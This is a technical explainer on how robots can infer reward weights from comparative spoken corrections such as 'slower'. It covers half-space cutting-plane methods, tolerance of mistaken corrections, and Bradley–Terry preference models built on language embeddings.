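# Comparative language corrections as directional constraints on reward weights

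## What "slower" tells a machine about its reward

A comparative correction is a remark that asks a machine for more or less of some quantity than its present motion has, such as "slower", "higher" or "farther from the table". People say such things to robot arms and partly self-driving cars, usually while the machine is in the middle of a task. Deciding what the machine should conclude from them is a problem in reward learning, the part of robotics and machine learning that infers what people want a machine to aim at from what they do and say. The alternative is for an engineer to write the aim down as a formula in advance, which is hard to do well. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) points out that even specialists tend to arrive at their formulas by trial and error. The results still go wrong in familiar ways.

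### Features, weights and the planner

A motion here means the whole course of a movement, for instance a robot arm carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table. A feature is a number computed from a motion, such as its average speed or its distance to the table. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much that feature counts, and the reward of a motion is the weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

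Here ξ is the motion, Φ(ξ) is the list of its features, and w is the vector of weights. Motions that stay farther from the table get a higher reward if the weight on distance to the table is positive, and a lower one if it is negative.

The machine does not know the person's weights. It has a current estimate of them, ŵ, and a planner, a program that searches the possible motions for the one with the highest reward under that estimate:

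ξ_R = the motion ξ that maximises ŵ · Φ(ξ)

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses both formulas for robot arms. If the planner has worked correctly, the robot's current motion is already the best one under its estimated reward weights. So if a person objects to that motion, the estimate must be wrong.

The list of features could be wrong instead of the weights. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model adds, broadens or removes features in response to remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and the robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The remarks never change the weights directly. Reading "slower" as evidence about weights requires assuming that the list already contains the features that matter.

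A weighted sum may look like a crude model of what anybody wants. The usual defence, which Shi and Knox take from Ng and Russell's work of 2000, is that it keeps the computation feasible and that any curvature can go into the features. A very small example shows how. Suppose the machine chooses only a speed v, and the reward is

R(v) = a·v − b·v²/2

Suppose a machine's reward depends on its speed v through two features, v and −v²/2, with weights a and b. The first weight represents the value of getting on with the job, and the second represents the drawbacks of high speed (spills, wear, a frightened bystander). The reward is quadratic in v but linear in a and b. Its slope with respect to v is a − b·v, which is zero at v = a/b, so for positive a and b the best speed is a/b. Let the current estimate be a = b = 1. The machine then moves at speed 1, and the person watching it says "slower".

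### Only the proportions count

Multiplying both weights by ten gives a best speed of 10/10, which is still 1. For any linear reward, multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales all the rewards equally and preserves their order, so the planner picks the same motion. (A negative multiplier would reverse the order.) Because only the direction of a weight vector matters, Shi and Knox treat it as a point on a sphere of radius one, which leaves n − 1 unknowns in a problem with n weights. In the example, the one remaining unknown is the ratio a/b.

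Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the person always picks the better motion, a learner cannot tell a reward from a positive multiple of it, even with unlimited comparisons between motions.

Their work also contains an exception, which arises when the person makes mistakes. Suppose people choose between motions according to a Boltzmann model, in which errors become rarer as the gap in reward grows. One person has weights a = 1 and b = 2, another has a = 10 and b = 20, and both want speed 0.5. Speed 0.5 beats speed 1 by 0.25 in reward for the first person and by 2.5 for the second. With the model's noise setting at one, the first person picks the slower motion about 56 percent of the time and the second about 92 percent. The error rate therefore reveals the scale of the weights,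 but only if the modeller has fixed the noise setting beforehand, because a steadier chooser with small weights would produce the same figures as an erratic one with large weights. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

A fixed term in the objective can also set the scale of the weights. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) minimises a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and allows that cost to include a penalty for ending far from the goal that has no adjustable weight. Doubling the other weights then changes the motion, because the penalty counts for relatively less. Without such a term, researchers mostly ignore scale. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which learns from speech and steering together, normalises the learned and true weights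 before measuring the error between them, so a learned vector that points in the right direction but is ten times too long has zero error.

### What a comparative gives and what it leaves out

*comparatives, semantics of* (Kennedy, 2004) describes a version of linguists' standard account of words like "slow", in which a gradable adjective combines a measure with an ordering. "Expensive", for example, relates an object to a degree of cost. Pairs such as "tall" and "short" differ in whether they describe an increasing or a decreasing property. "Fast" and "slow" work the same way, with speed as the measure, so a person who says "slower" picks out a quantity and a direction along it.

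A person who calls out "slower" to a moving robot means "slower than you are going now", but doesn't specify a final speed. Winn and Muresan (2018), in *'Lighter' Can Still Be Dark*, treat colour words the same way. Their model takes a reference colour and a word such as "lighter" and produces a direction in colour space that starts from the reference. A navy blue made lighter may still be dark, and a robot that slows from 1 to 0.9 has obeyed even if 0.9 is still fast. In the example, "slower" is equally consistent with a best speed of 0.9 or 0.1.

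Because "slower" is relative to the current motion, the same preference can lead to opposite corrections. A person whose preferred speed is 0.5 says "slower" to a machine moving at 1 and "faster" to one moving at 0.2. These corrections are consistent, and together they narrow down the preferred speed more than either does alone, but only if the machine has recorded which motion each one was about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* models corrections this way, as a person's response to the gap they see between the current motion and the one they have in mind.

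A comparative describes a difference between two motions without indicating which one a person prefers. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a model on pairs of robot motions labelled with phrases such as "move faster". They note that this label can be correct for a pair even when users want the robot to move slowly. The phrase becomes evidence about the reward only when a person says it as a correction, and only on the assumption that they are trying to improve the motion. That assumption fails if they are joking or testing the brakes.

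Under that assumption, the remark can separate concerns that a plain choice between two motions mixes together. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a robot to move quickly and stay away from fragile objects. If this user must choose between a quick motion close to the objects and a slow one far from them, they have to settle the trade-off before answering. Their answer carries at most one bit of information, and that bit reflects both concerns. "Faster" addresses speed alone, but it does not show how much distance the user would give up for speed, which is what the proportions of the weights express.

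### This motion, or every motion after it

When a person says "slower", the machine might apply the correction only to its current motion, or it might treat the correction as evidence about a reward that also governs later motions.

Ordinary speech often both directs a present choice and conveys preferences that apply to later ones. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), the sentence "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out a flight to book now and also suggests a general liking for JetBlue that could guide a later booking. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies the balance between these two functions by modeling a teacher who guides a mushroom picker. An instruction names the mushroom to take, while a description gives the value of a feature, for example that blue is worth −2. The teacher wants the picker to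 do well over H rounds, so gives weight 1/H to the present choice and 1 − 1/H to future ones. In simulations over all 84 possible starting situations, instructions did better when H was small, and descriptions did better once the picker had to act alone for longer.

"Slower" fits neither of their categories neatly. It is phrased like an instruction but doesn't single out an action, and it refers to a feature but gives no value for it. Their model still suggests that a lasting interpretation is worth the risk when the machine will go on acting without supervision.

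Some systems only edit the motion and learn no reward. Tien and colleagues' system takes the current motion and a remark, then selects from a stored set the motion whose difference from the current one best matches the remark. Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of procedure for 15 rounds with simulated users in two simulated robot environments. The motions improved steadily but stopped short of the best available. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the procedure not using feedback from earlier rounds, so the robot can cycle among good but suboptimal motions. A reward learned from the whole history of remarks should avoid this, since an earlier "slower" still affects the reward when the next remark is about the table.

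*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) tested physical corrections with people. It compared two versions of a robot arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, staying close to a table and avoiding a laptop. One version gave way when pushed and then returned to its planned path. The other changed its reward weights and planned a new path. Participants spent less effort and less time pushing the second version on all three tasks. However, the researchers had shown participants the motion to aim for, so everyone wanted a change that lasted to the end of the task. The study doesn't show how often people want such lasting changes outside a laboratory.

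Treating a passing wish as a lasting one also causes problems. Abi Nader and colleagues mention a driver who slows the car near a construction zone, perhaps out of general caution, concern for the workers, or because of a supposed speed limit. If the machine's only relevant features are functions of speed, it cannot represent the construction zone, and one remark made there would make it drive slowly on an empty road.

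### The update from a push

The simplest rule for turning a correction into new weights comes from this work on pushing. A physical correction, whether a push, a pull or a turn of the wheel, yields a second motion to set beside the first. Bajcsy and colleagues spread the effect of the push smoothly along the planned path to get the motion the person seems to intend, ξ_H. The feature change is then ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), the features of the corrected motion minus those of the original. The rule is

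new weights = old weights + α·ΔΦ

where α is a positive step size. If the corrected motion has more of some feature, the weight on that feature goes up.

Losey and colleagues derive the rule in full. They assume that the person's intended motion has a high reward under the true weights, with some noise and a penalty for effort, and that the true weights probably lie near the machine's initial estimate. After an approximation, the most probable weights after a single correction are those that maximise

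w · ΔΦ − ‖w − ŵ‖²/(2α)

The first term favours weights under which the corrected motion earns much more reward than the original. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = ŵ + α·ΔΦ. Losey and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning from improved motions use nearly the same formula, derived in other ways.

In the running example, suppose the person pushes the machine from speed 1 down to 0.5 instead of speaking. The features v and −v²/2 go from (1, −0.5) to (0.5, −0.125), a change of (−0.5, 0.375). With α = 0.5, the new weights are a = 0.75 and b = 1.1875, and the new best speed is about 0.63. With α = 1, it is about 0.36, well below the speed the person pushed for. The rule gets the direction right, but the size of the change depends on α, which the engineer chose. It also depends on the scale of the weights, even though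 scale doesn't affect the initial motion. Starting from a = b = 10, the same push with α = 0.5 lowers the best speed only to about 0.96.

The word "slower" doesn't give the machine a second motion to compare with the first, so there is no feature change to put into the rule. There are three main ways around this. Jin and colleagues, whose method needs only the direction of a correction, treat it as a constraint that rules out weights. Yang and colleagues construct an altered motion from the remark and treat the remark as a noisy preference for that motion over the current one. Abi Nader and colleagues have a language model directly estimate the direction and size of the shift in the weights. The three approaches differ on whether phrases such as "a bit" or "much too" should determine how far the weights move, how speech compares with a push as evidence, and what happens to the inference when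 the best value of a feature lies in the middle of its range.

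## The correction as a constraint that rules out weights

Someone who says "slower" to a robot usually knows that it is going too fast, but may not know what speed they would prefer, let alone how much a reward weight should change. The best argument for treating the correction as a constraint is that the robot then uses only its direction, so the person only has to get the direction right.

Jin and colleagues argue geometrically that a push of a definite size improves the motion only if it doesn't overshoot too far, and that the room for error shrinks as the motion gets better. In the running example, suppose the person's best speed is 0.5. From speed 1, any push that lands between 0 and 1 helps. From speed 0.6, the push has to land between 0.4 and 0.6. "Slower" is correct in both cases. For a robot with many motors, the correct directions fill half of the space of possible input changes,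 however close the robot's motion is to the one the person wants.

### From a slope to a half-space

Jin and colleagues assume that a correction points in a direction in which the person's true cost falls, or, in terms of rewards, in which the true reward rises. Now change the current motion very slightly in that direction. Each feature changes at some rate. Collect these rates in a vector g and call the person's true weights w*. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, it changes at the rate w* · g, and the assumption becomes

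w* · g > 0

The machine can compute every entry of g from its own motion and the correction, so w* is the only unknown, and the constraint is linear in w*. The true weights therefore lie in a half-space, the set of all weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary. Discarding the weight vectors on the other side is called a cut.

The boundary passes through the current estimate ŵ. The current motion maximizes the reward under ŵ, so a very small change in any direction leaves that reward unchanged to first order, and ŵ · g = 0. The correction therefore shows which side of the boundary the true weights lie on, but not how far they are from ŵ. If the objective also contains a term with no adjustable weight, the inequality gains a known constant, but the boundary still passes through ŵ.

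Computing g is most of the work. Extra torque on a joint at one moment alters the arm's position at every later moment, so the machine has to carry the small change forward through its equations of motion. Jin and colleagues do this by building up derivatives along the planned motion one time step at a time.

The derivation assumes smooth features, smooth dynamics, and a person with a consistent goal. Some rewards have several separate peaks, for instance when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If a person who would accept either route steers left on one run and right on the next, they violate the assumption of a consistent goal even though neither correction is a mistake.

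### What a spoken word lacks

The corrections in Jin and colleagues' experiments were key presses, and each key stood for a change in the inputs to the motors. In a two-joint arm, for example, the "up" key added a counterclockwise torque at the first joint. A push on the robot's hand can also be treated as a change in inputs, because a standard formula converts the force into joint torques. The word "slower" doesn't specify a change in inputs, so before the machine can compute g, it has to find a change of motion that matches the word and that it can carry out.

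The second condition is easy to overlook. A quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, can't slide sideways without tilting first, so "more to the left" has to be translated into a tilt before anyone can compute how it would change the features. Jin and colleagues give cases like this as one reason for working with inputs instead of positions.

Several changes in motion would usually match a correction such as "slower". An arm can slow down evenly along its whole path, or only near the table. If slowing down keeps a cup over a laptop for longer, and time over the laptop is a feature, then g needs an entry for that too. Different choices give different half-spaces, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. A designer has to add a rule, perhaps that "slower" means the smallest change in the inputs that lowers the average speed. That rule is an assumption about what people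 mean, which a key press doesn't require.

In the running example, there is only one way to slow down. At v = 1, a small reduction in speed lowers the feature v and raises the feature −v²/2 at the same rate, so g = (−1, 1). The constraint is −a + b > 0, or a < b. This means the best speed is below 1, which is what the person meant.

When the machine has only the word "slower" to go on, it is safe to assume a very small change in speed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes a correction as w · ΔΦ ≥ 0, where ΔΦ is the feature change between two complete motions from the same starting state. If the machine takes "slower" to mean a drop from 1 to 0.5, ΔΦ is (−0.5, 0.375), as it was for the push, and the constraint is a ≤ 0.75b. This rules out the weights of a person whose best speed is 0.9, who would also have said "slower" but prefers speed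 1 to speed 0.5. If the assumed drop is only to 0.9, the constraint becomes a ≤ 0.95b, and the limit approaches b as the assumed change shrinks. Whether "much slower" would justify assuming a larger change is a separate question.

Requiring a common starting state limits how far corrections can narrow the weights. The same paper proves that comparisons between motions from different starting states can narrow them further. The difference matters mainly when the machine later uses the learned weights in situations where nobody corrected it.

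### Why the weight on speed need not drop

A much simpler rule would require the weight on speed to be lower after the correction "slower" than it was before. With the current estimate at a = b = 1, this rule would keep only the weight vectors with a < 1.

Suppose the person's true weights are (2, 4). Their best speed is 0.5, so they are right to say "slower", but the rule rejects their weights because 2 is more than 1. It also keeps (0.5, 0.25), even though the best speed for those weights is 2. The derived constraint, a < b, correctly keeps the first pair and rejects the second.

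This example depends on scale, since the weights (2, 4) express the same preferences as (0.5, 1), and 0.5 is below 1. With two positive weights, we can fix this by setting the length of every weight vector to one before applying the rule. The rule then works because on a quarter circle the ratio a/b can't fall unless a falls.

With three features it doesn't. Suppose the third feature is distance to the table, which doesn't change with speed. Equal weights of unit length are about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). A person who wants a slightly slower robot and cares much less about the table might have weights of about (0.64, 0.70, 0.31). They say "slower" because the ratio a/b has fallen from 1 to 0.91, but their weight on speed has risen from 0.58 to 0.64. The shortcut again rules out the person's true weights. The derived constraint, with g = (−1, 1, 0), keeps them because 0.70 is more than 0.64.

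How fast the machine goes depends on the balance among all the features that change with speed, so the weight on speed alone does not represent the preference about speed. The remark is evidence about the overall balance.

### The cutting-plane algorithm

One cut still leaves a large region of possible weights. Jin and colleagues shrink it with a cutting-plane method, a standard technique in optimisation:

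1. Start with a box of weight vectors large enough to contain the true ones.
2. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, and take its centre as the current estimate.
3. Plan the best motion for that estimate and carry it out.
4. When the person corrects the motion, compute the half-space.
5. Remove every weight vector outside it, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 matters because the boundary always passes through the estimate, at an angle set by the person's correction. If the estimate were near an edge of the region, a cut at some angles would remove very little. When the estimate is the ellipsoid's centre, each cut leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights, by a theorem that Jin and colleagues take from Tarasov's 1988 work. After k corrections, at most (1 − 1/r)^k of the original volume remains.

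In the running example, suppose both weights start between 0 and 2 and the person's best speed is 0.4.

| Speed tried | Remark | Best speeds still possible | Area left (from 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "slower" | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | "slower" | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | "faster" | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.375 | "faster" | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

The next speed is 0.4375. The machine halves the range each time, and with r = 2 the guaranteed fraction is exactly one half. It never learns scale, because every boundary passes through the origin and no correction can shorten the wedge. The estimate of b therefore stays at 4/3 after the first cut.

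For a general limit on the number of corrections, let R bound the size of each weight at the start, and stop when the volume falls below that of a box reaching ε to either side in each dimension. The limit is

K = r · ln(R/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/r))

With r = 4, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 4 × 3.912 / 0.2877 = 54.4, so 55 corrections are enough. Jin and colleagues used these values for a simulated pendulum. Their box ran from 0 to 5 in each dimension, not from −5 to 5, so by the same reasoning 45 corrections would have been enough. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, and for ten weights it is 372, which is more corrections than a person would want to give a robot.

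If a cut passes through the centre of gravity instead, it removes at least 37 percent of the volume however many weights there are. This lowers the limits to 35 for four weights and 86 for ten, but finding the centre of gravity takes a lot of computation. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region is easy to compute, but it shifts if someone measures a feature in centimetres instead of metres. Shi and Knox use the analytic centre. Because they compose the questions themselves, as pairs of imaginary motions for a person to compare, they can choose the tilt of each cut, which a machine that waits for corrections such as "slower" cannot do. With that choice, the number of questions they need grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

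*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the ellipsoid's centre with a random point from the region over 50 simulated runs. It took 11.8 corrections on average with the centre and 11.9 with the random point, which had a somewhat wider spread. The centre's advantage is therefore mostly the guarantee and steadier behaviour.

A small volume doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, because the region can be long and thin, like the wedge in the example. Jin and colleagues treat ε as an indicator of the distance to the true weights, and it can't be more than that. The motion often becomes correct well before the weights do. In their pendulum simulations, the motion settled after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20. In a test with a real quadrotor, one novice, who had practised in simulation, needed three key presses to get it through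 a gate whose position the planner didn't know. The weights were probably still far from settled by then.

### One wrong remark

All of these guarantees assume that the person's corrections are right. If the person whose best speed is 0.4 mistakenly says "faster" at speed 0.5, the machine rules out best speeds below 0.5 and tries 0.75. The person says "slower" there, and again at 0.625 and 0.5625. The speeds it tries get closer to 0.5 but never go below it, so the machine never reaches 0.4.

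None of the later remarks contradicts the mistaken one, since each of them fits a best speed just above 0.5. The method never produces a contradiction, because every boundary passes through a point inside the region and so leaves part of the region on either side. Shi and Knox present this as a benefit of their approach, and it is one for a person who makes no errors, but it also means that a mistake never shows up as an inconsistency. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for preferences between pairs of motions, which is that a single false answer removes the true reward from the region and no later answer can bring it back. That paper, which Wanxin Jin also co-wrote, criticises his earlier cutting method for lacking any protection against such errors.

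Jin and colleagues handle mistaken corrections by averaging. The machine collects several corrections before each cut, either at different moments of one run or over repeated runs of the same motion, and only their average has to point the right way. If each remark is right nine times in ten and errors are independent, ten cuts from single remarks are all correct about 35 percent of the time. Basing each cut on a majority of three remarks raises this to about 75 percent. However, this requires three times as many remarks, and it doesn't correct errors that repeat, such as when a person consistently misjudges the robot's speed because of where they are standing.

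The machine computes the cut from its planned motion, not the motion it carried out, and Jin and colleagues argue that this keeps execution noise out of the learning. But the person reacts to the motion they see. If the arm moves faster than planned, "slower" may be a response to the motors' error rather than the plan, and the machine will still use the correction to rule out weights.

### Detecting that the truth lies outside the box

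Xie and colleagues (2024) consider the case where the initial box doesn't contain the true weights. Their robots use model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. The task objective is fixed, and people's corrections teach the robot a safety limit. This limit is again defined by a weighted sum of features, which the planned motion has to keep below zero. One feature's weight is fixed at one, which removes the problem of scale. The planner adds a penalty that grows steeply as the motion approaches the limit.

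Each correction yields two half-spaces. The first follows from the assumption that the correction lowers the true cost, here the task cost plus the penalty, and its boundary passes through the current estimate. The second follows from Xie and colleagues' assumption that people step in before an accident, so the motion planned at that moment must still be safe under the person's own weights, which is another linear inequality. The estimate is again the centre of the largest ellipsoid, so each correction still leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the remaining volume. Since nobody has one exact set of weights in mind, the learner only has to reach a small ball of acceptable ones. The maximum number of corrections is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ball's volume to the box's volume, divided by ln(1 − 1/r).

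Xie and colleagues prove that if the box contains no acceptable weights, the region of weights not yet ruled out shrinks to nothing at the edge of the box, because corrections keep moving the estimate towards true weights outside it. So once the machine has used up its allowed corrections, it can check whether the estimate is very close to an edge. If it is, the box was probably wrong. The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum with true weights of 0.6 and 1 and a box that stopped at 0.8. The estimates moved steadily towards the edge, and the run ended after seven corrections.

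The proof behind the test assumes that acceptable weights exist somewhere outside the box for the same list of features. If the list lacks the feature that the person cares about, there may be no such weights anywhere, and the theorem doesn't apply. The test also won't reliably catch a wrong cut. In the example of the mistaken "faster", the estimate settles near a = 2/3 and b = 4/3, well inside a box that runs from 0 to 2, although it is pressed against the boundary that the mistaken cut created.

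Xie and colleagues had fifteen people teach a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot, with ten trials in each game. A drone trial succeeded after six flights in a row to varying targets without a collision, and a trial in either game failed if the person gave up or needed more than 25 corrections. People succeeded in 89.3 percent of trials in both games, and the successful trials took an average of 15.7 and 16.5 corrections. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, and succeeded in 84 percent of trials with an average of 6.9 corrections. These are good results for novices. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to mistaken corrections that cut away the wrong part of the region, such as a false "up" at the start of a drone trial. They suggest loosening each inequality by a small margin, or filtering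 out suspicious corrections before cutting, but leave both to future work.

The drone game also showed how much the learned limit depends on where people intervene. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge and people corrected it there. The learned limit matched the top edge but was useless at the bottom. People had made no mistakes, but their corrections gave no information about the bottom edge.

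### Cuts that tolerate mistakes

The 2025 successor by Xie and colleagues replaces the single cut with a vote. The machine gathers preferences in batches of N, and every candidate reward gets one vote for each preference it agrees with. With no tolerance for error, a candidate needs all N votes to survive. If the designer assumes that at most a share γ of each batch is false, a candidate needs only (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down. The true reward loses votes only on false preferences, so it always survives if the assumption holds.

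Allowing for mistaken corrections leaves a larger region of possible weights. Suppose a person whose best speed is 0.4 says "slower" at 1, "faster" at 0.5 (the mistake) and "faster" at 0.2. Enforcing all three corrections would keep only best speeds between 0.5 and 1. If a best speed has to satisfy only two of the three, 0.4 survives, but so does every other speed above 0.2, including 3. The machine needs more corrections to rule those out.

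Xie and colleagues tested the vote on six simulated tasks. A program answered according to the true reward, with some of its answers flipped. On a walking task, where a planner with the true reward scored 473, their method scored 459 with no false answers and 417 with 30 percent false. A standard preference-learning method fell from 444 to 277. In these comparisons γ matched the real share of false answers, which a designer wouldn't normally know. Setting γ too high seems fairly harmless. With 20 percent of answers false, a γ of 30 percent made little difference, but a γ of zero hurt performance badly.

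The guarantee is more fragile than those scores suggest, because it depends on the error rate in each batch, not the average rate. If someone errs independently one time in five, about a third of their batches of ten will contain more than two errors. With γ at 20 percent, the true reward would remain after ten batches only about one time in fifty. The rewards that do remain may still be good enough to plan with, but the proof doesn't claim that. The answers also came from a program choosing between pairs of motions, and nobody has yet shown the same robustness for spoken corrections.

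A similar idea appeared earlier in the theory of contextual search, where a learner tries to find a hidden vector from yes-or-no answers. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) uses an algorithm that keeps every candidate the answers have contradicted no more than a set number of times, and cuts the region only when it finds a flat boundary with all of those candidates on one side. The region therefore stays convex, so methods based on its centre and volume still work, whereas a vote can leave a region in several pieces. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) instead uses a statistical margin wide enough to keep the true hypothesis in the region with high probability. This works if the true hypothesis fits the feedback best on average, so it helps with random errors but not with a consistent bias.

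Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, instead test a constraint before adopting it. Their system, TRACE, extracts possible requirements from a user's remarks, such as "I wanted something from the 90s". For each requirement, it generates several results that satisfy it, and adopts it only if none of the user's replies contradicts it. In a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73 percent of the time with 20 attempts and 86 percent with 60, while the best prompting method in the comparison reached 42 and 48 percent.

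A robot could not directly test "slower" in this way, because a wrong comparative may never lead to a contradiction, as a wrong decade soon does. After the mistaken "faster" at 0.5, every speed that satisfies the proposal is above 0.5. The person would reply "slower" to each of them, which the proposal allows, so the robot would pass the test and commit to the error. It would have to go back to 0.5 and listen again, because only a reply at that speed or below can reveal the mistake.

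All of these methods still eventually rule out candidates for good. Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, instead spread a density over the candidate vectors and adjust it after each answer, so a candidate on the wrong side of the boundary loses density but can regain it. Their bound on the learner's total loss adds the number of corrupted answers to the loss from learning without any, so each corrupted answer raises the bound by about a constant amount.

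## The correction as a noisy preference for an altered motion

If a person says "faster" by mistake, methods that permanently remove weights can't recover. One remedy is to treat the remark as a choice that the person probably, but not certainly, got right. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to put many kinds of feedback in this form. The designer lists the options the person could have chosen and decides which motion each option stands for. The person is then assumed to choose according to the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with the reward of its motion. A parameter β sets how reliable the person is. As β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option, and each choice imposes hard constraints on the reward.

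With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If motions A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, and β is one, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. Among the many arguments they collect for the model, one starts from the rule that odds should multiply. If A's odds against B are two to one and B's odds against C are three to one, then A's odds against C should be six to one. This rule leads to a model in which the log of the odds is a difference between two scores.

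The model compares two motions, and "slower" comes with only one. Yang and colleagues construct the other from the remark.

### One space for motions and remarks

They train two networks together. One turns a motion, recorded as camera images and readings from the robot's own sensors, into a vector φ. The other is T5, a language model that other researchers had already trained on text, and it turns a remark into a vector ψ with the same number of entries. The training data are triples of a motion A, a motion B and a sentence that describes how B differs from A. For each triple, training lowers the loss

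−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

which is small when the remark's vector points the same way as the arrow from A to B. "Move faster" therefore becomes a direction in the space, and motions farther along it are faster. A further penalty keeps the motion vectors no longer than about 1 and the remark vectors close to length 1, whatever the words.

For the simulated tests, Yang and colleagues recorded 448 motions in Robosuite, where an arm picks up a cube near a bottle, and 324 in Meta-World, where an arm presses a button. They used GPT-3.5 to expand short lists of phrases such as "move higher" and "move lower" to 629 sentences for Robosuite and 660 for Meta-World. A program then matched sentences to pairs of motions by computing features such as height and speed. The labels therefore reflect measured differences, including ones a person watching might not notice.

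On motions and sentences held out of training, the remark's vector pointed the right way in 84.9 percent of cases in Robosuite and 82.9 percent in Meta-World, where chance is 50 percent. With T5 unchanged and only the motion network trained, accuracy was 76.3 and 73.4 percent. An error rate of about one in six doesn't mean that one remark in six is encoded wrongly, because each case combines a sentence with a pair of motions. A pair with nearly equal speeds can easily be misclassified even if the direction for "faster" is sound.

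### The imagined motion

When a user watches a motion with vector φ and makes a remark with vector ψ, the system adds the two. The sum φ + ψ stands for an imagined motion that has changed in the way the user asked. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that the user prefers it to the motion on show:

P(imagined motion preferred) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

Here r is the learned reward, a neural network that takes a vector from the shared space and returns a number. Training adjusts r to lower the average of −log P over all the remarks so far. Yang and colleagues call this average the explicit loss.

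Jeon and colleagues had already pointed out that a motion a person has improved by hand can be treated as the winner of a comparison with the original. With a language correction, nobody produces the improved motion. It is only a point in the space, and there may be no real motion at that point. Real motions have vectors of length 1 or less, and the remark adds a step of about length 1, so the sum often lands outside the region that real motions occupy. The reward network therefore learns partly from points that it will never need to score.

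### What the person left unsaid

A user who says "farther from the stove" could have said "faster" or "higher" instead. Yang and colleagues take the choice of topic as further evidence. They assume that the chosen remark probably offers a bigger improvement than any other remark would have. For each remark, they draw k other sentences from their collection, and for each of these, with vector ψ′, they apply the same model again:

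P(chosen remark better than unsaid one) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′))

The implicit loss is the average of −log P over these pairs, and the reward network trains on the sum of both losses. Some sampled sentences will paraphrase the chosen one. These should do little harm, because their vectors nearly coincide with the chosen vector, so the two rewards are almost equal.

Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic. Jeon and colleagues illustrate it with "Do not go into the water", an instruction that a robot could satisfy by standing still. But a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. In the full version of Jeon and colleagues' model, the person chooses among all the available sentences at once, whereas Yang and colleagues break the choice into pairs.

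The implicit loss is meant to recover how much one feature matters compared with another, which a bare "slower" leaves out. It can get this wrong because people's choice of which feature to correct also depends on how far off each one is. Suppose a user gains 3 units of reward per unit of speed and 1 per unit of distance to the table, and the motion shown is 0.1 units too slow and 1 unit too close. Correcting the speed would gain 0.3 and correcting the distance would gain 1, so the user asks for more distance. Because the implicit loss compares steps of about equal length, fitting it to this correction makes distance worth more per step than speed, when speed is actually worth more. The error should partly average out over many different motions, since the user will mention speed more often when it is clearly wrong.

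### The gradient for a linear reward

The explicit loss is easiest to analyse when the reward is a weighted sum, r(φ) = w · φ. The difference in reward between the imagined and the original motion is then

w · (φ + ψ) − w · φ = w · ψ

and the original motion has cancelled. The loss for one remark is −log σ(w · ψ). Its gradient with respect to the weights is −σ(−w · ψ) ψ, so a step of gradient descent with step size α gives

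new w = old w + α · σ(−w · ψ) · ψ

This update resembles the one from a push, with the remark's vector in place of the feature change. The extra factor σ(−w · ψ) is the probability the model assigned to the opposite preference. It is near 1 when the weights strongly conflict with the remark (w · ψ far below 0), one half when w · ψ = 0, and near 0 when the weights already fit the remark (w · ψ far above 0).

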